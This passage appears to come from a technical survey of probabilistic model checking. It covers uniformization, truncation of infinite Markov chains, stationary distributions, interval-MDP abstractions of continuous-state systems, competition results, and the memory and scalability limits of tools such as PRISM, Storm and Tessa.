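PRISM uses steady-state detection by default, and its manual suggests turning it off with `-nossdetect` if round-off causes problems. Turning it off is also a sensible check for any model that combines fast and slow rates. The accuracy of the result then depends only on the truncation bound and rounding errors.

### Stiffness

Uniformization needs slightly more than $qt$ multiplications, and the fastest state in the model determines $q$. It can therefore be slow on stiff models, whose rates differ by many orders of magnitude. If one transition has a rate of $10^6$ per second and the query covers a year, or $3.15\cdot 10^7$ seconds, then $qt$ is about $3\cdot 10^{13}$. Even if each multiplication took a microsecond, the computation would take a year.

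The best remedy depends on where the fast transitions occur. Adaptive uniformization helps if they occur only in states that soon become unlikely, because it adjusts $q$ to the states the chain is likely to be in at each time. In the pump model, only "new" needs a rate of 12. After 2.3 years, the probability of still being in that state is below $10^{-12}$, and from then on $q = 4.5$ is enough.

PRISM offers a version called fast adaptive uniformization, which explores the model during the computation and discards any state whose probability falls below $10^{-12}$. It therefore also suits models with very many states, but it can't handle nested formulas.

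If the fast transitions never stop, the modeller can replace them with their average effect. Suppose a network link switches between good and bad a million times per second and is bad half the time, and a device fails at a rate of 0.5 per year while the link is bad. A model that omits the link and uses a failure rate of 0.25 per year gives almost the same answer in a few steps. The tool does not check that this replacement is accurate, so the modeller has to justify it separately.

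A small model can also be solved by repeated squaring. Computing $P^2$, $P^4$, $P^8$ and so on covers $3\cdot 10^{13}$ steps in about 45 squarings. This is impractical for large models because the matrix soon has few zeros left. Each squaring can also double the relative rounding error, so an initial error of $10^{-16}$ may grow to 0.004 after 45 squarings.

### Infinite chains

Some continuous-time models have infinitely many states, for example because a queue can grow without limit or a cell can contain any number of molecules. Within a fixed time, a run is usually very unlikely to leave a small part of such a model, so a tool can leave out the rest.

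According to the *Roadmap Document on Stochastic Analysis* (2012), INFAMY implemented the first CSL algorithm based on truncation. It first calculates how many transitions away from the initial state it has to explore for the requested accuracy, and then checks the resulting finite model. The drawback is that the number of states can grow exponentially with the distance explored, and many of them may be very unlikely.

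*STAMINA* (Neupane, Myers and colleagues, 2019) truncates the model by probability instead of distance. The tool gives the initial state a probability estimate of 1 and divides each state's estimate among its successors in proportion to the transition probabilities. It explores a state further only if the state's estimate is above a threshold. It redirects all transitions that leave the explored part to a single absorbing state.

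The tool then uses uniformization to compute the probability $p$ of satisfying the requirement within the explored part, and the probability $r$ of ending in the absorbing state. The true probability lies between $p$ and $p+r$, since the runs that left the explored part might all have failed or all have succeeded. The estimates only guide the exploration, so a bad estimate widens the interval but doesn't make it wrong. If the interval is too wide, the tool divides the threshold by 1,000 and continues. For most formulas, it also stops exploring wherever the outcome is already certain.

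One test model describes a genetic switch that should stay off but can turn on by mistake. With a truncation threshold of $10^{-3}$, the bounds on the probability that this happens within one cell cycle were 0 and 0.70, too wide to be useful. With a threshold of $10^{-9}$, the truncated model had 4,820 states and the bounds were 0.0131 and 0.0136.

Neupane and colleagues also compared the two tools on other models, including some large finite ones, with a permitted error of 0.001:

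| Model | States, STAMINA | States, INFAMY | Time, STAMINA | Time, INFAMY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server polling 12 stations | 19,000 | 74,000 | 24 s | 3 s |
| Server polling 20 stations | 113,000 | 31.5 million | 107 s | 1,498 s |
| Robot on a 32 × 32 grid | 696,000 | 1.6 million | 320 s | 510 s |
| Network of 5 unlimited queues | 2.5 million | 7.0 million | 1,986 s | 1,776 s |

STAMINA always needed fewer states, but it was not always faster, partly because it may have to analyse several truncated models in turn. It originally worked only with PRISM. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* reports that it can now use Storm as well.

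Merging states is an alternative to truncating the state space. *Harmonic-Mean Aggregation of Continuous-Time Markov Chains with Reachability Error Bounds* (2026) presents a method for merging states that bounds the resulting error.

### Long-run probabilities

A run of a finite chain eventually enters a bottom component, a strongly connected component that no transition leaves, and stays there. The tool therefore computes the long-run probability of a state in a bottom component by multiplying the probability of entering that component by the share of time that a run inside it spends in the state. States outside the bottom components have long-run probability 0.

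The pump model has two bottom components, {working, broken} and {unusable}. A new pump enters the first with probability 0.75. In that component, the pump alternates between working for 2 years and being broken for 2/9 of a year on average, so it works $2/(2+2/9) = 90\%$ of the time. The long-run probability of "working" is therefore $0.75\cdot 0.9 = 0.675$. Using the embedded chain without the delays would incorrectly give 50% instead of 90%, because it visits the two states equally often.

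For larger components, tools traditionally solve the equations $\pi Q = 0$ with an iterative method and stop when the values barely change, which does not guarantee an accurate result. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (Meggendorfer, 2023) computes bounds instead. For a discrete-time chain, the method calculates the probability of being in a state $s$ after $m$ steps from each possible starting state. The long-run probability of $s$ is a weighted average of these probabilities, so it lies between the smallest and the largest.

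Mertens, Katoen and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Computing Expected Visiting Times and Stationary Distributions in Markov Chains*, found a faster approach. They pick a state in the component, start a run there and end it on its first return. The share of this cycle that the run spends in each state is the long-run probability of that state, as in the calculation for the pump. The expected number of visits to the states satisfies

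$$x_s = \iota_s + \sum_{s'} x_{s'}\,P(s',s),$$

where $\iota_s$ is the probability of starting in $s$ and the sum covers all states from which the run can still continue. In continuous time, the tool divides each $x_s$ by the exit rate of $s$. If interval iteration computes the visits with a relative error of at most $\varepsilon$, the relative error in the long-run probabilities is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$.

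Solving the same equations once also gives the probability of entering each bottom component, whereas the traditional method solves a separate system for each. This makes a large difference when verifying an algorithm that simulates a fair die with coin tosses, because every face is its own bottom component. Mertens and colleagues verified the algorithm for a die with 32,000 faces, whose model has 4.8 million states, within half an hour.

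They also computed expected visits for 62 benchmark instances. Value iteration with the usual stopping test gave 7 wrong results and GMRES gave 2, while interval iteration gave none. For the long-run probabilities of 79 instances, none of Storm's methods gave wrong results. The new approach was consistently faster than the old one, and its fastest version used GMRES, which does not guarantee accurate results. Interval iteration was slower than LU decomposition.

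Truncating an infinite chain is harder for long-run probabilities than for the probability of meeting a deadline, because a run has unlimited time to leave the explored part. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state and tends to decrease when the chain is far from its normal states. Take a queue with an average of one arrival per minute and, while it isn't empty, two departures per minute, and assign $n^2$ to a queue of length $n$. The expected change in $n^2$ per minute is 1 for an empty queue and $3-2n$ for any other, so it is never above 1, and it is at most $-99$ for queues longer than 50. The long-run average change can't be negative, because $n^2$ can't fall forever. If $p$ is the long-run probability of a queue longer than 50, then $(1-p) - 99p \ge 0$, so $p$ is at most 0.01.

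This bound is valid but very loose, since the true value is about $4\cdot 10^{-16}$. A function that grows exponentially gives a much tighter bound. *Model Checking CSL for Markov Population Models* (2011) uses Lyapunov functions to check the $S$ operator on infinite models. Glynn and Zheng (2025), in *A Regeneration-based a Posteriori Error Bound for a Markov Chain Stationary Distribution*, solve the truncated chain and use the solution to bound the error. Their bound also requires a Lyapunov function, but it tends to be much tighter than bounds calculated before the chain is solved.

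### Adding choices

Markov automata combine exponential delays with the choices of an MDP. Hensel and colleagues give the example of assigning jobs to processors so as to maximise the probability of finishing them all within a time limit. *Model Checking Algorithms for Markov Automata* (Hatefi and Hermanns, 2012) treats continuous-time Markov chains as a special case.

Without a deadline, the tool can handle choices by ignoring the delays and solving an ordinary MDP. With a deadline, the best action can depend on the exact time left. Suppose a worker has one hour to finish a job. Careful work finishes it at a rate of 1 per hour. Hurried work finishes it at a rate of 2 per hour but also ruins it at a rate of 2 per hour.

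Let $V$ be the highest probability of success with a given amount of time left. Extra time raises $V$ at the rate $1-V$ if the worker spends it carefully, and at the rate $2(1-V) - 2V$ if the worker hurries. Hurrying is better when $V$ is below 1/3, which happens when less than $\tfrac14\ln 3$ hours, or about 16.5 minutes, remain.

| Policy | Probability of finishing within an hour |
|---|---|
| always hurry | 0.491 |
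| always work carefully | 0.632 |
| work carefully, then hurry for the last 16.5 minutes | 0.677 |

Uniformization can evaluate either of the first two policies, but it can't find the third. The best policy depends on the exact time, which can only be estimated from the number of ticks in the uniformized chain.

A simple solution divides the hour into $n$ short intervals and assumes that at most one transition happens in each. The error is at most $(qt)^2/(2n)$. In this example $qt$ is 4, so an error of $10^{-6}$ requires eight million intervals. Uniformization of a chain without choices needs only 18 terms for the same $qt$ and error.

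## Finite abstractions of continuous-state systems

Unlike a continuous-time chain, whose states are discrete, a continuous-state system has variables, such as a room's temperature or a car's position, that can take any value in a range. A tool therefore can't list its states. The usual remedy is to build a finite abstraction, a finite model that approximates the continuous one, and to bound the error this introduces.

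### Staying safe for T steps

We go back to counting time in steps. The next state is a function of the current state $x_k$, a control input $u_k$ and random noise $w_k$:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k).$$

If the noise in each step is independent of the past, the system is an MDP with infinitely many states, and the inputs are its actions. It has a density $t(y \mid x, u)$ instead of a probability for each next state, and the integral of this density over a region is the probability of landing there.

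Let $S$ be the set of safe states, and let $V_k(x)$ be the highest probability of staying in $S$ for the next $k$ steps. Then $V_0(x) = 1$ for every safe $x$, and

$$V_k(x) = \max_u \int_S t(y \mid x, u)\, V_{k-1}(y)\, dy.$$

This is the step-bounded Bellman update from earlier sections with an integral in place of the sum.

As an example, let $x$ be the difference in degrees between a room's temperature and its set point. In each step, the heating halves the difference and the weather adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5, so $x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k + w_k$. There is no control input. The room is safe while $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and we want the probability that it stays safe for five steps. Because the state is one-dimensional and the density is smooth, we can compute this probability by numerical integration, which gives 0.718 from $x = 0$, 0.695 from $x = 0.5$ and 0.624 from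 $x = 1$. We can use these values to check the methods below, which also work where direct integration is impractical or gives no guarantee.

### Gridding

Gridding turns the system into a finite model in three steps:

1. Cut the safe set into cells and add one state for everything outside.
2. Pick a representative point in each cell, usually its centre.
3. For each pair of cells, compute the probability that one step from the first cell's representative ends in the second cell.

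With two cells, $[-1, 0]$ and $[0, 1]$, the representatives are −0.5 and 0.5. From 0.5, the next state has mean 0.25 and lies in $[0, 1]$ with probability 0.625, in $[-1, 0]$ with probability 0.302 and outside the safe set with probability 0.073. The other cell is symmetric, so the finite model stays safe with probability 0.927 in each step and about 0.68 over five steps. From any starting state in the safe set, the true five-step probability differs from the model's by at most 0.06.

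### How the error adds up

In general we don't know the true value, so we need a bound on the difference. Suppose moving the current state by a distance $d$ changes the density at any point by at most $h\,d$. The number $h$ is called a Lipschitz constant. Let $L$ be the volume of the safe set, let $\eta$ be the largest distance between a state and its representative, and let $e_k$ be the largest error after $k$ steps. The error has two parts:

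- Replacing a state by its representative changes the density by at most $h\eta$ at each point of $S$. Since $V_{k-1}$ is never above 1, the integral changes by at most $hL\eta$.
- Using the finite model's values for the remaining $k-1$ steps adds at most $e_{k-1}$, because an average of errors cannot exceed the largest of them.

So $e_k \le hL\eta + e_{k-1}$, and since $e_0 = 0$,

$$e_T \le T\,h\,L\,\eta.$$

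Wooding and Lavaei (2024) give the same formula in *IMPaCT*. The maximum over inputs doesn't change the argument, but a grid over the inputs adds a similar term.

*Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process* (2015) calculates a Lipschitz constant of $1/(\sigma^2\sqrt{2\pi e})$ for Gaussian noise added directly to the state. Our system halves the state first, which halves the constant to 0.484. With two cells, $\eta = 0.5$ and the bound is $5 \cdot 0.484 \cdot 2 \cdot 0.5 = 2.42$. A bound above 1 is useless for a probability, although the actual error is at most 0.06. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 with this bound, we need 484 cells.

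The tool described in *FAUST$^2$* (2014) automates this calculation. The user enters the number of steps and the largest acceptable error. Doubling the number of steps halves the permitted cell width, which multiplies the number of cells by 2 in one dimension and by 64 in six dimensions. If the number of steps is unlimited, no grid is fine enough to keep the error within the user's limit.

### Intervals instead of representatives

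The alternative to using representatives is to compute, for each pair of cells, the smallest and largest probability of moving from the first to the second, over all starting points in the first cell. The result is an interval MDP, whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within given intervals.

In the room example with two cells, the starting points in $[0, 1]$ give these intervals:

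| Next | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $[0, 1]$ | 0.477 | 0.683 |
| $[-1, 0]$ | 0.157 | 0.477 |
| outside | 0.046 | 0.160 |

To obtain a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, the tool runs value iteration and assumes the worst distribution that the intervals allow:

$$V_k(s) = \max_a \min_{p} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V_{k-1}(s').$$

Here $p$ ranges over all distributions whose entries lie within the intervals for $s$ and $a$. The upper bound uses a maximum over $p$ instead of the minimum. In the example, the room leaves the safe set with probability 0.160 per step in the worst case and 0.046 in the best. Over five steps, the probability of staying safe therefore lies between $0.840^5 = 0.418$ and $0.9545^5 = 0.792$. With the same two cells, the gridding formula gave no information.

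Halving the cells roughly halves the gap:

| Starting cell | True values | Bounds with 2 cells | Bounds with 4 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| $[0, 0.5]$ | 0.695 to 0.718 | 0.418 to 0.792 | 0.590 to 0.769 |
| $[0.5, 1]$ | 0.624 to 0.695 | 0.418 to 0.792 | 0.531 to 0.745 |

An interval MDP is a special case of a robust MDP, in which the distribution for each action may be any member of a given set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys how value iteration and policy iteration extend to robust MDPs. PRISM and Storm can solve interval MDPs.

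### Finding the worst distribution

Finding the minimum over $p$ is a small linear program, but sorting solves it faster. The tool sorts the next states by their current values, from lowest to highest. It gives every state its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability in that order, raising each state to its upper bound before moving to the next.

Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024), in *IntervalMDP.jl*, use an example with three states, where $q_3$ is the target. After one round of value iteration, the worst-case values are 0.2 for $q_1$, 0.4 for $q_2$ and 1 for $q_3$. The second update of $q_1$ compares two actions:

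| Next state | Value | Interval for $a_1$ | Worst case for $a_1$ | Interval for $a_2$ | Worst case for $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q_1$ | 0.2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.6 |
| $q_2$ | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 |
| $q_3$ | 1 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 |

For $a_1$, the lower bounds add up to 0.3, which leaves 0.7 to distribute. State $q_1$ receives 0.5 of this, $q_2$ receives the remaining 0.2, and $q_3$ stays at its lower bound. The worst-case value is $0.5 \cdot 0.2 + 0.3 \cdot 0.4 + 0.2 \cdot 1 = 0.42$. The same procedure gives 0.34 for $a_2$, so the policy picks $a_1$. For the best case, the tool sorts the states in descending order of value.

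The order can change from round to round, so the tool has to sort again for each update. This work suits graphics processors. Mathiesen and colleagues timed a 200-step query on an interval MDP with 42,634 states and 48 million transitions. PRISM took 1,235 seconds, while their tool took 372 seconds on an ordinary processor and 30 seconds on a graphics card. On models with fewer than about 25,000 transitions, the graphics card's overhead outweighed the time it saved.

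### Why no separate error term is needed

Suppose the lower bounds $\ell_{k-1}(j)$ are correct, so that every state in cell $j$ has a true value of at least $\ell_{k-1}(j)$. Take any state $x$ in cell $i$, and let $T(j \mid x)$ be its true probability of moving to cell $j$. Then

$$V_k(x) \;\ge\; \sum_j T(j \mid x)\,\ell_{k-1}(j) \;\ge\; \min_p \sum_j p_j\,\ell_{k-1}(j) \;=\; \ell_k(i).$$

The second inequality holds because the minimum is taken over all distributions within the intervals, including the true one. The bounds are correct after every step and for every grid, however coarse. With control inputs, the bound holds for a controller that looks up the current cell and applies the input the policy assigns to that cell.

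This abstraction makes the analysis pessimistic. *Abstraction-based Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) describes an environment that can pick any transition probabilities within the bounds at each step. In the two-cell example, the lower bound corresponds to a room that is at the edge of the safe set at every step.

There may be no actual state with the worst-case distribution. In the four-cell version, the worst case from $[0, 0.5]$ puts probability 0.344 on the two outer cells together, while no state in that cell puts more than 0.302 there. In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) address this by using probability intervals for clusters of cells as well as for single cells. An upper bound of 0.302 on the two outer cells together would rule out this impossible case. Solving such models again requires linear programs, so they also propose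 a simpler type that assigns a fixed probability to each cluster but leaves open which cell within it is reached.

### The number of cells

Both approaches suffer from state explosion. A grid with 100 cells per dimension has 10,000 cells in two dimensions and $10^{12}$ in six. Storing one 8-byte number per cell in six dimensions takes 8 terabytes, not counting the transitions.

Storing the transitions usually exhausts memory first, because Gaussian noise can carry the system from any cell to any other. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh et al., 2025) gives the tool IMPaCT's results for a vehicle model with only three dimensions and 7,938 cells. The lower-bound and upper-bound transition matrices took 7.4 GB each. Building the abstraction took 49 minutes, and solving it took about two.

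Tools reduce this cost in several ways.

**Adaptive grids** start coarse, and the tool then splits only the cells that contribute most to the error. In six dimensions, halving every cell along every axis multiplies the number of cells by 64, but doing this to only a tenth of them multiplies it by about 7. *StocHy* (2019) reports models with up to 12 continuous variables by this method. The number of variables is not very informative by itself, since even three cells per dimension give over half a million cells in 12 dimensions.

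An abstraction can exploit **decoupled structure** when the noise affects each dimension independently. The probability of reaching a cell is then a product with one factor per dimension, so the tool can store intervals for the factors. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024) criticises the standard construction for ignoring such structure. For a seven-dimensional building model with 4,915,200 cells, each cell and input needs at most 65 intervals inside the grid instead of 4.9 million. IntervalMDP.jl built this abstraction in 6 seconds and stored it in 781 MB, whereas full matrices like those of IMPaCT would take about 1.5 million GB each.

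**Sampling** can be used to estimate the intervals instead of calculating them, for example when the system's equations are unknown. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) constructs interval MDPs from observed transitions. For nonlinear systems, its method requires a limit on how strongly the next state can depend on the current one, so that samples from one point also give information about nearby points. Intervals estimated from samples are correct only with a certain confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, if 1,000 estimated probabilities must all be within 0.01 of the truth with 99% confidence, each needs about 61,000 samples.

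*Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) simulates only from the centre of each cell and uses a safety margin to account for other starting points. If a run from the centre stays far enough from every limit, runs from elsewhere in the cell stay within the limits too.

**Model reduction** removes dimensions before gridding. The tool SySCoRe reduced the seven-dimensional building model to two dimensions, which made a grid of nine million cells feasible. The tool needed 71 seconds and 5.3 GB to find a controller that keeps one room within half a degree of its set point over six time steps, with a guaranteed probability of up to 0.973.

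SySCoRe subtracts from its guarantee the probability that the reduced model fails to track the original closely. For a four-dimensional version of the building, this probability was 0.0054 per step, or 0.027 over five transitions. SySCoRe also guaranteed 0.973 for this version, so the subtraction accounts for the whole difference from 1. With longer horizons, the guarantee fell to 0.958 and then to 0.847.

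A similar abstraction can cover a neural-network controller if the tool splits cells wherever the network's action changes, as Bacci and Parker do in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

### Bounds that prove nothing

The ARCH competition shows how often the intervals are too wide. The following table gives IntervalMDP.jl's 2025 results, with bounds averaged over all cells and times that include both building and solving the abstraction. The upper bound is for the controller that the tool found, so a different controller might exceed it.

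| System | Dimensions | Cells | Time | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot | 2 | 1,681 | 20 s | 0.9998 | 1.00 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 2,500 | 21 s | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| Automated anaesthesia | 3 | 4,800 | 1 s | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Building | 4 | 1,225 | 0.2 s | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Building | 7 | 4,915,200 | 2.2 hours | below $10^{-10}$ | above 0.9999 |
| Vehicle | 7 | 157,500 | 31 hours | 0 | not reported |

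Only the robot's bounds are tight. For the seven-dimensional building, more than two hours of computation produced almost uninformative bounds, although SySCoRe's result suggests that a good controller exists. The comparison with SySCoRe is inexact because implementations of this benchmark use different dynamics.

The vehicle run failed for a simpler reason. A cell counts as part of the target only if it lies entirely inside the target. The grid had six cells along each position axis, so each cell was four units wide, too large to fit. The lower bound was certain to be 0 before the 31-hour run began. Checking that at least one cell lies inside the target is quick, and aligning the grid with the edges of the target and the unsafe regions, where possible, avoids the problem.

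The proceedings of the next edition, EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026), contain no report on stochastic models, so these are the latest competition results. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Bu, Kundu and colleagues (2026) ran StochasticBarrier.jl, a tool that normally builds interval Markov chains, but only on models without randomness.

The controller is proved safe if the lower bound meets the requirement, and it fails if the upper bound doesn't. A lower bound near 0 doesn't by itself mean that the system is unsafe. If the requirement lies between the two bounds, simulating the controller gives a rough estimate of the true probability, which shows whether a finer grid is likely to help.

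Interval bounds remain correct over an infinite horizon, but Wooding and Lavaei warn that for safety the lower and upper bounds often end at 0 and 1, or both at 0. When both are 0, the answer may well be right. With Gaussian noise, the room in the example leaves its safe range with probability at least 0.046 in every step, so it is certain to leave eventually. A safety requirement for such a system therefore has to include a time limit.

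Bounds of 0 and 1 arise when a cell contains some states that can leave the safe set in one step and others that can't. Suppose the noise in the room is uniform between −0.6 and 0.6. The room can leave the safe set only from states more than 0.8 from the set point, with a probability of at most 1/12 per step. With two cells, the upper bound is 1 because the room never leaves in the best case, and the lower bound is 0 because it leaves with probability 1/12 in every step in the worst case. The true probability of staying safe forever is 0, since every run eventually drifts more than 0.8 from the set point and leaves the safe set. Cells of width 0.1 are small enough to bring the upper bound to 0.

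Plain value iteration has the same stopping problem here when there is no time limit. IMPaCT therefore uses interval iteration, but it doesn't first search the graph for states where a run can stay forever. In a package-delivery benchmark with 625 cells, such states made one controller take 691 seconds to compute, while the controller for the return trip took 20 seconds.

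## How large a model can be checked

The grid from the previous section, with 100 cells in each of six dimensions, has $10^{12}$ cells, and even ten modules with ten states each can produce $10^{10}$ combinations. Memory is usually the first limit on such models.

### Memory per state

A sparse matrix stores each transition in about 12 bytes, 8 for its probability and 4 for the index of the next state. If each state has five transitions and the solver keeps two 8-byte values per state, each state takes $5\cdot 12 + 2\cdot 8 = 76$ bytes.

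| States | Memory |
|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 76 MB |
| $10^8$ | 7.6 GB |
| $10^{10}$ | 760 GB |
| $10^{12}$ | 76 TB |

Four bytes can number only about 4.3 billion states, so the last two rows are somewhat too low.

Real tools need more memory than this because, during exploration, they also have to keep each state's variable values to recognise states they have already found. In *Explicit Model Checking of Very Large MDP using Partitioning and Secondary Storage*, Hartmanns and Hermanns (2015) ran mcsta on several models that fit into 8 GB, and their measurements come to roughly 200 to 300 bytes per state. On PRISM's user forum, Joachim guessed that the explicit engine can handle tens of millions of states with 32 GB, which allows at least 320 bytes per state.

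Adding memory does little to increase the number of variables or modules a model can have. A thousand times as much memory holds a thousand times as many states, which is enough for about ten more binary variables, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, or three more modules with ten states each. The number of reachable states can be much smaller than the number of possible combinations of values, but it often grows at a similar rate.

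### Reported limits

According to PRISM's FAQ, the default hybrid engine can normally handle $10^7$ to $10^8$ states on a typical PC, and the MTBDD engine has reached $10^{10}$ or $10^{11}$ states in some case studies. The FAQ is undated, but the hybrid engine's limit probably comes from a time when a typical PC had a few gigabytes of memory, because that engine mainly needs memory for the values, and two values for each of $10^8$ states take only 1.6 GB.

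The larger figure fits results from the 2000s. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention a 2006 study of the Bluetooth protocol that built and analysed several Markov chains with more than $10^{10}$ states. The following table lists other very large numerical analyses, including some from earlier sections.

| Model and query | Year | States | Method | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin protocol, 10 processes | early 2000s | 5.2 billion | decision diagrams | 1 GB machine | 8.4 s per round |
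| File transfer, two probabilities with a deadline | 2015 | 3.6 billion | disk | 1.8 GB | 7.6 hours |
| Wireless network, expected time to deliver a packet | 2015 | 2.2 billion | disk | 3.5 GB | 10.3 hours |
| Chemical reactions | 2020 | 1 billion | removing states during exploration | 25 MB | over 5 hours |
| One-way grid of rooms, reachability | 2024 | 660 million | solving each kind of room once | 16 GB limit | 58 s |

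The results for circuits with up to $10^{27}$ states are not in the table because they relied on rounding small values to zero.

The newer results in the table are no larger than the old ones, perhaps partly because fewer tools now rely on decision diagrams throughout. Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026) observe in *UMB* that probabilistic model checkers now very often store and solve models explicitly. The arithmetic above applies directly to models handled this way.

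### Checking a model from disk

Disks hold far more than main memory, but they are slow when a program jumps between distant places in a file. Ordinary exploration and value iteration do this constantly. Hartmanns and Hermanns avoid most of these jumps by dividing the model into partitions:

1. The user supplies a formula that assigns each state to a partition, for example by the value of a clock.
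2. The tool loads the states of one partition and explores from there. It writes the transitions to a file, and when it finds a state that belongs elsewhere, it adds that state to the other partition's queue on disk. It visits the partitions in turn until it finds nothing new.
3. For value iteration, the tool loads the transitions of one partition, together with the values of the partitions to which it leads. It iterates until the values settle, saves them and moves on. It repeats the whole pass until no partition changes.

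If the clock only moves forward, the tool can start with the last partition and needs only one pass. It reads and writes every file from beginning to end, so it can compress the files. Compression reduced disk use by a factor of 7 to 10 with almost no effect on running time.

The largest model describes the transfer of a file in 128 pieces over an unreliable channel, with a deadline of 512 time units. It has 3.57 billion states, split into 2,177 partitions of at most 4.8 million states each. The run used 30 GB of an external magnetic disk, on a machine with 8 GB of memory.

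This method works particularly well for models with deadlines. In a model of a file server, raising the deadline from 100 to 800 time units increased the number of states from 18 million to 181 million. Memory use stayed at 0.2 GB, and the total time rose from about 2 to 27 minutes.

The method fails if one partition is too large. On a 2.6-billion-state model of a protocol for sharing a network cable, it ran out of memory, probably because the formula distributed the states unevenly. In the next smaller version, one partition held a quarter of all states. PRISM's hybrid engine also ran out of memory on the large version, and its MTBDD engine did not finish within 12 hours.

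All these disk-based runs used plain value iteration, so the results have no guaranteed error.

### Building, searching and computing

A statement that a tool "handles" a billion states can refer to building the model, answering a question about its graph, or computing a probability. Hartmanns and Hermanns timed the first and last of these separately:

| Model | Method | States | Building | Computing |
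|---|---|---|---|---|
| File transfer with a deadline | disk | 3,573 million | 419 min | 38 min |
| Wireless network, probability | disk | 2,187 million | 503 min | 31 min |
| Wireless network, expected time | disk | 2,187 million | 503 min | 114 min |
| Coin protocol, 8 processes | disk | 169 million | 34 min | 660 min |
| Coin protocol, 8 processes | MTBDD | 169 million | a few seconds at most | 39 min |

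For the first two models, a faster solver would save little time. For the coin protocol, it would save almost all of it.

Tools can answer graph questions, such as whether a failure state is reachable, on far larger models than they can compute probabilities for. The structured models mentioned earlier, with more than $10^{30}$ states, are about $10^{20}$ times the size of the Bluetooth models, but a tool may not be able to compute a probability on them.

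If building takes most of the time, it is better to build the model only once. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed a binary file format for this purpose, which PRISM, Storm and mcsta can all read and write. One tool can build and save the model, and several others can then check different properties in parallel. In tests on 36 benchmark models, Storm loaded such files much faster than it rebuilt the models from their descriptions.

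### Why the number of states is a poor guide

The figure of 76 bytes per state assumes five transitions per state. In the self-stabilising ring from the section on decision diagrams, every process that holds a token tosses a coin in each step, so a state with $k$ tokens has $2^k$ successors. With $n$ processes, where $n$ is odd, the model has $2^n$ states but $3^n + 1$ transitions. For 17 processes, this gives 131,072 states and 129 million transitions, which take 1.5 GB instead of the 10 MB expected at 76 bytes per state. For 21 processes, the transitions take 126 GB, although the model has only two million states.

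Having many actions in each state has a similar effect. An MDP with 10,000 states and 100 actions per state, in which every action can lead to every state, has ten billion transition probabilities. At 8 bytes each, they take up 80 GB, about as much as a model with a billion states and five transitions per state.

Convergence can matter even more than memory. With a billion states and five transitions each, one round of value iteration reads about 60 GB of matrix data, which takes a second at a memory bandwidth of 60 GB per second. A thousand rounds take 17 minutes. Interval iteration needs 14 million rounds for the 41-state model $M_{20}$, and that many rounds on the billion-state model would take more than five months.

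The same problem occurs in a realistic model, the coin protocol, whose processes move a shared counter up and down at random until it reaches a limit. Raising the parameter for this limit from 2 to 6 multiplied the number of states by 2.8 and the disk-based computing time by 6.3. At 7, the model had 195 million states and the disk-based run exceeded its 12-hour time limit, even though Hartmanns and Hermanns had loosened the stopping tolerance from $10^{-6}$ to 0.02. The MTBDD engine needed 50 minutes.

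Sometimes the right algorithm for the query matters most. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a model of an attack on Bitcoin with 11,475 states, exponential delays and a deadline. Storm reduced it to 7,551 states and saved it in under three seconds, and mcsta then answered the query in 13 seconds. They stopped Storm's own algorithm for such deadlines after two minutes without a result.

Higher precision also reduces the size of model that can be checked, which is why exact rational search solved so few instances in the tests by Hartmanns and colleagues. A run that finishes may still give a wrong result. On the file-transfer model without a deadline, PRISM's MTBDD engine incorrectly returned 0 for every probability it computed.

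### Clusters and graphics processors

A cluster combines the memory of many machines. *Inside madupite* (Gargiani, Sieber and colleagues, 2025) presents a solver that distributes the states of a discounted MDP over many processes. One test model has 100,000 states, 100 actions per state and about 150 successors per action, which gives 1.5 billion transitions. From runs with up to 48 processes, the paper estimates that 95% of the work can run in parallel. The remaining 5% limits the speedup to a factor of 20, however many processes the user adds. The solver requires a discount factor below 1, so it does not directly apply to the undiscounted problems of model checking.

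Graphics processors are fast at the multiplications in value iteration. *On the Scalability of the GPUexplore* (2018) cites early work that made value iteration up to 18 times as fast as on an ordinary processor. *Towards End-to-End GPU Acceleration of PCTL Model Checking* describes a checker that also builds the Markov chain on the graphics card and keeps all the relevant data there.

These cards usually have less memory than the computer they are installed in. Mathiesen and colleagues solved an interval MDP in 30 seconds on a card with 6 GB, and they name memory as the common bottleneck of tools for such models.

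*Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents Tessa, a tool that computes the probability that a Markov chain reaches a target within a given number of steps. Tessa saves memory by not storing the transition matrix. It stores the current probability of every combination of variable values in one large array, and translates the model's commands into operations that turn this array into the one for the next step.

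This works best when each state has very many successors. In one test model, factories go on strike or resume work with probabilities that depend on the weather. With 16 factories, there are 65,536 combinations of strikes. If any combination can follow any other, there are 4.3 billion transitions, which would take 52 GB to store. An array with one probability per combination takes half a megabyte.

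Li and colleagues ran Tessa on a graphics card with 11 GB of memory and compared it with Storm and other tools running on an ordinary processor. On three families of models, including the self-stabilising ring, Tessa was more than 100 times as fast on the largest instance that any other tool could solve (17 processes for the ring). Part of the gain comes from the hardware. Storm generally needs less memory than Tessa for models with few transitions per state.

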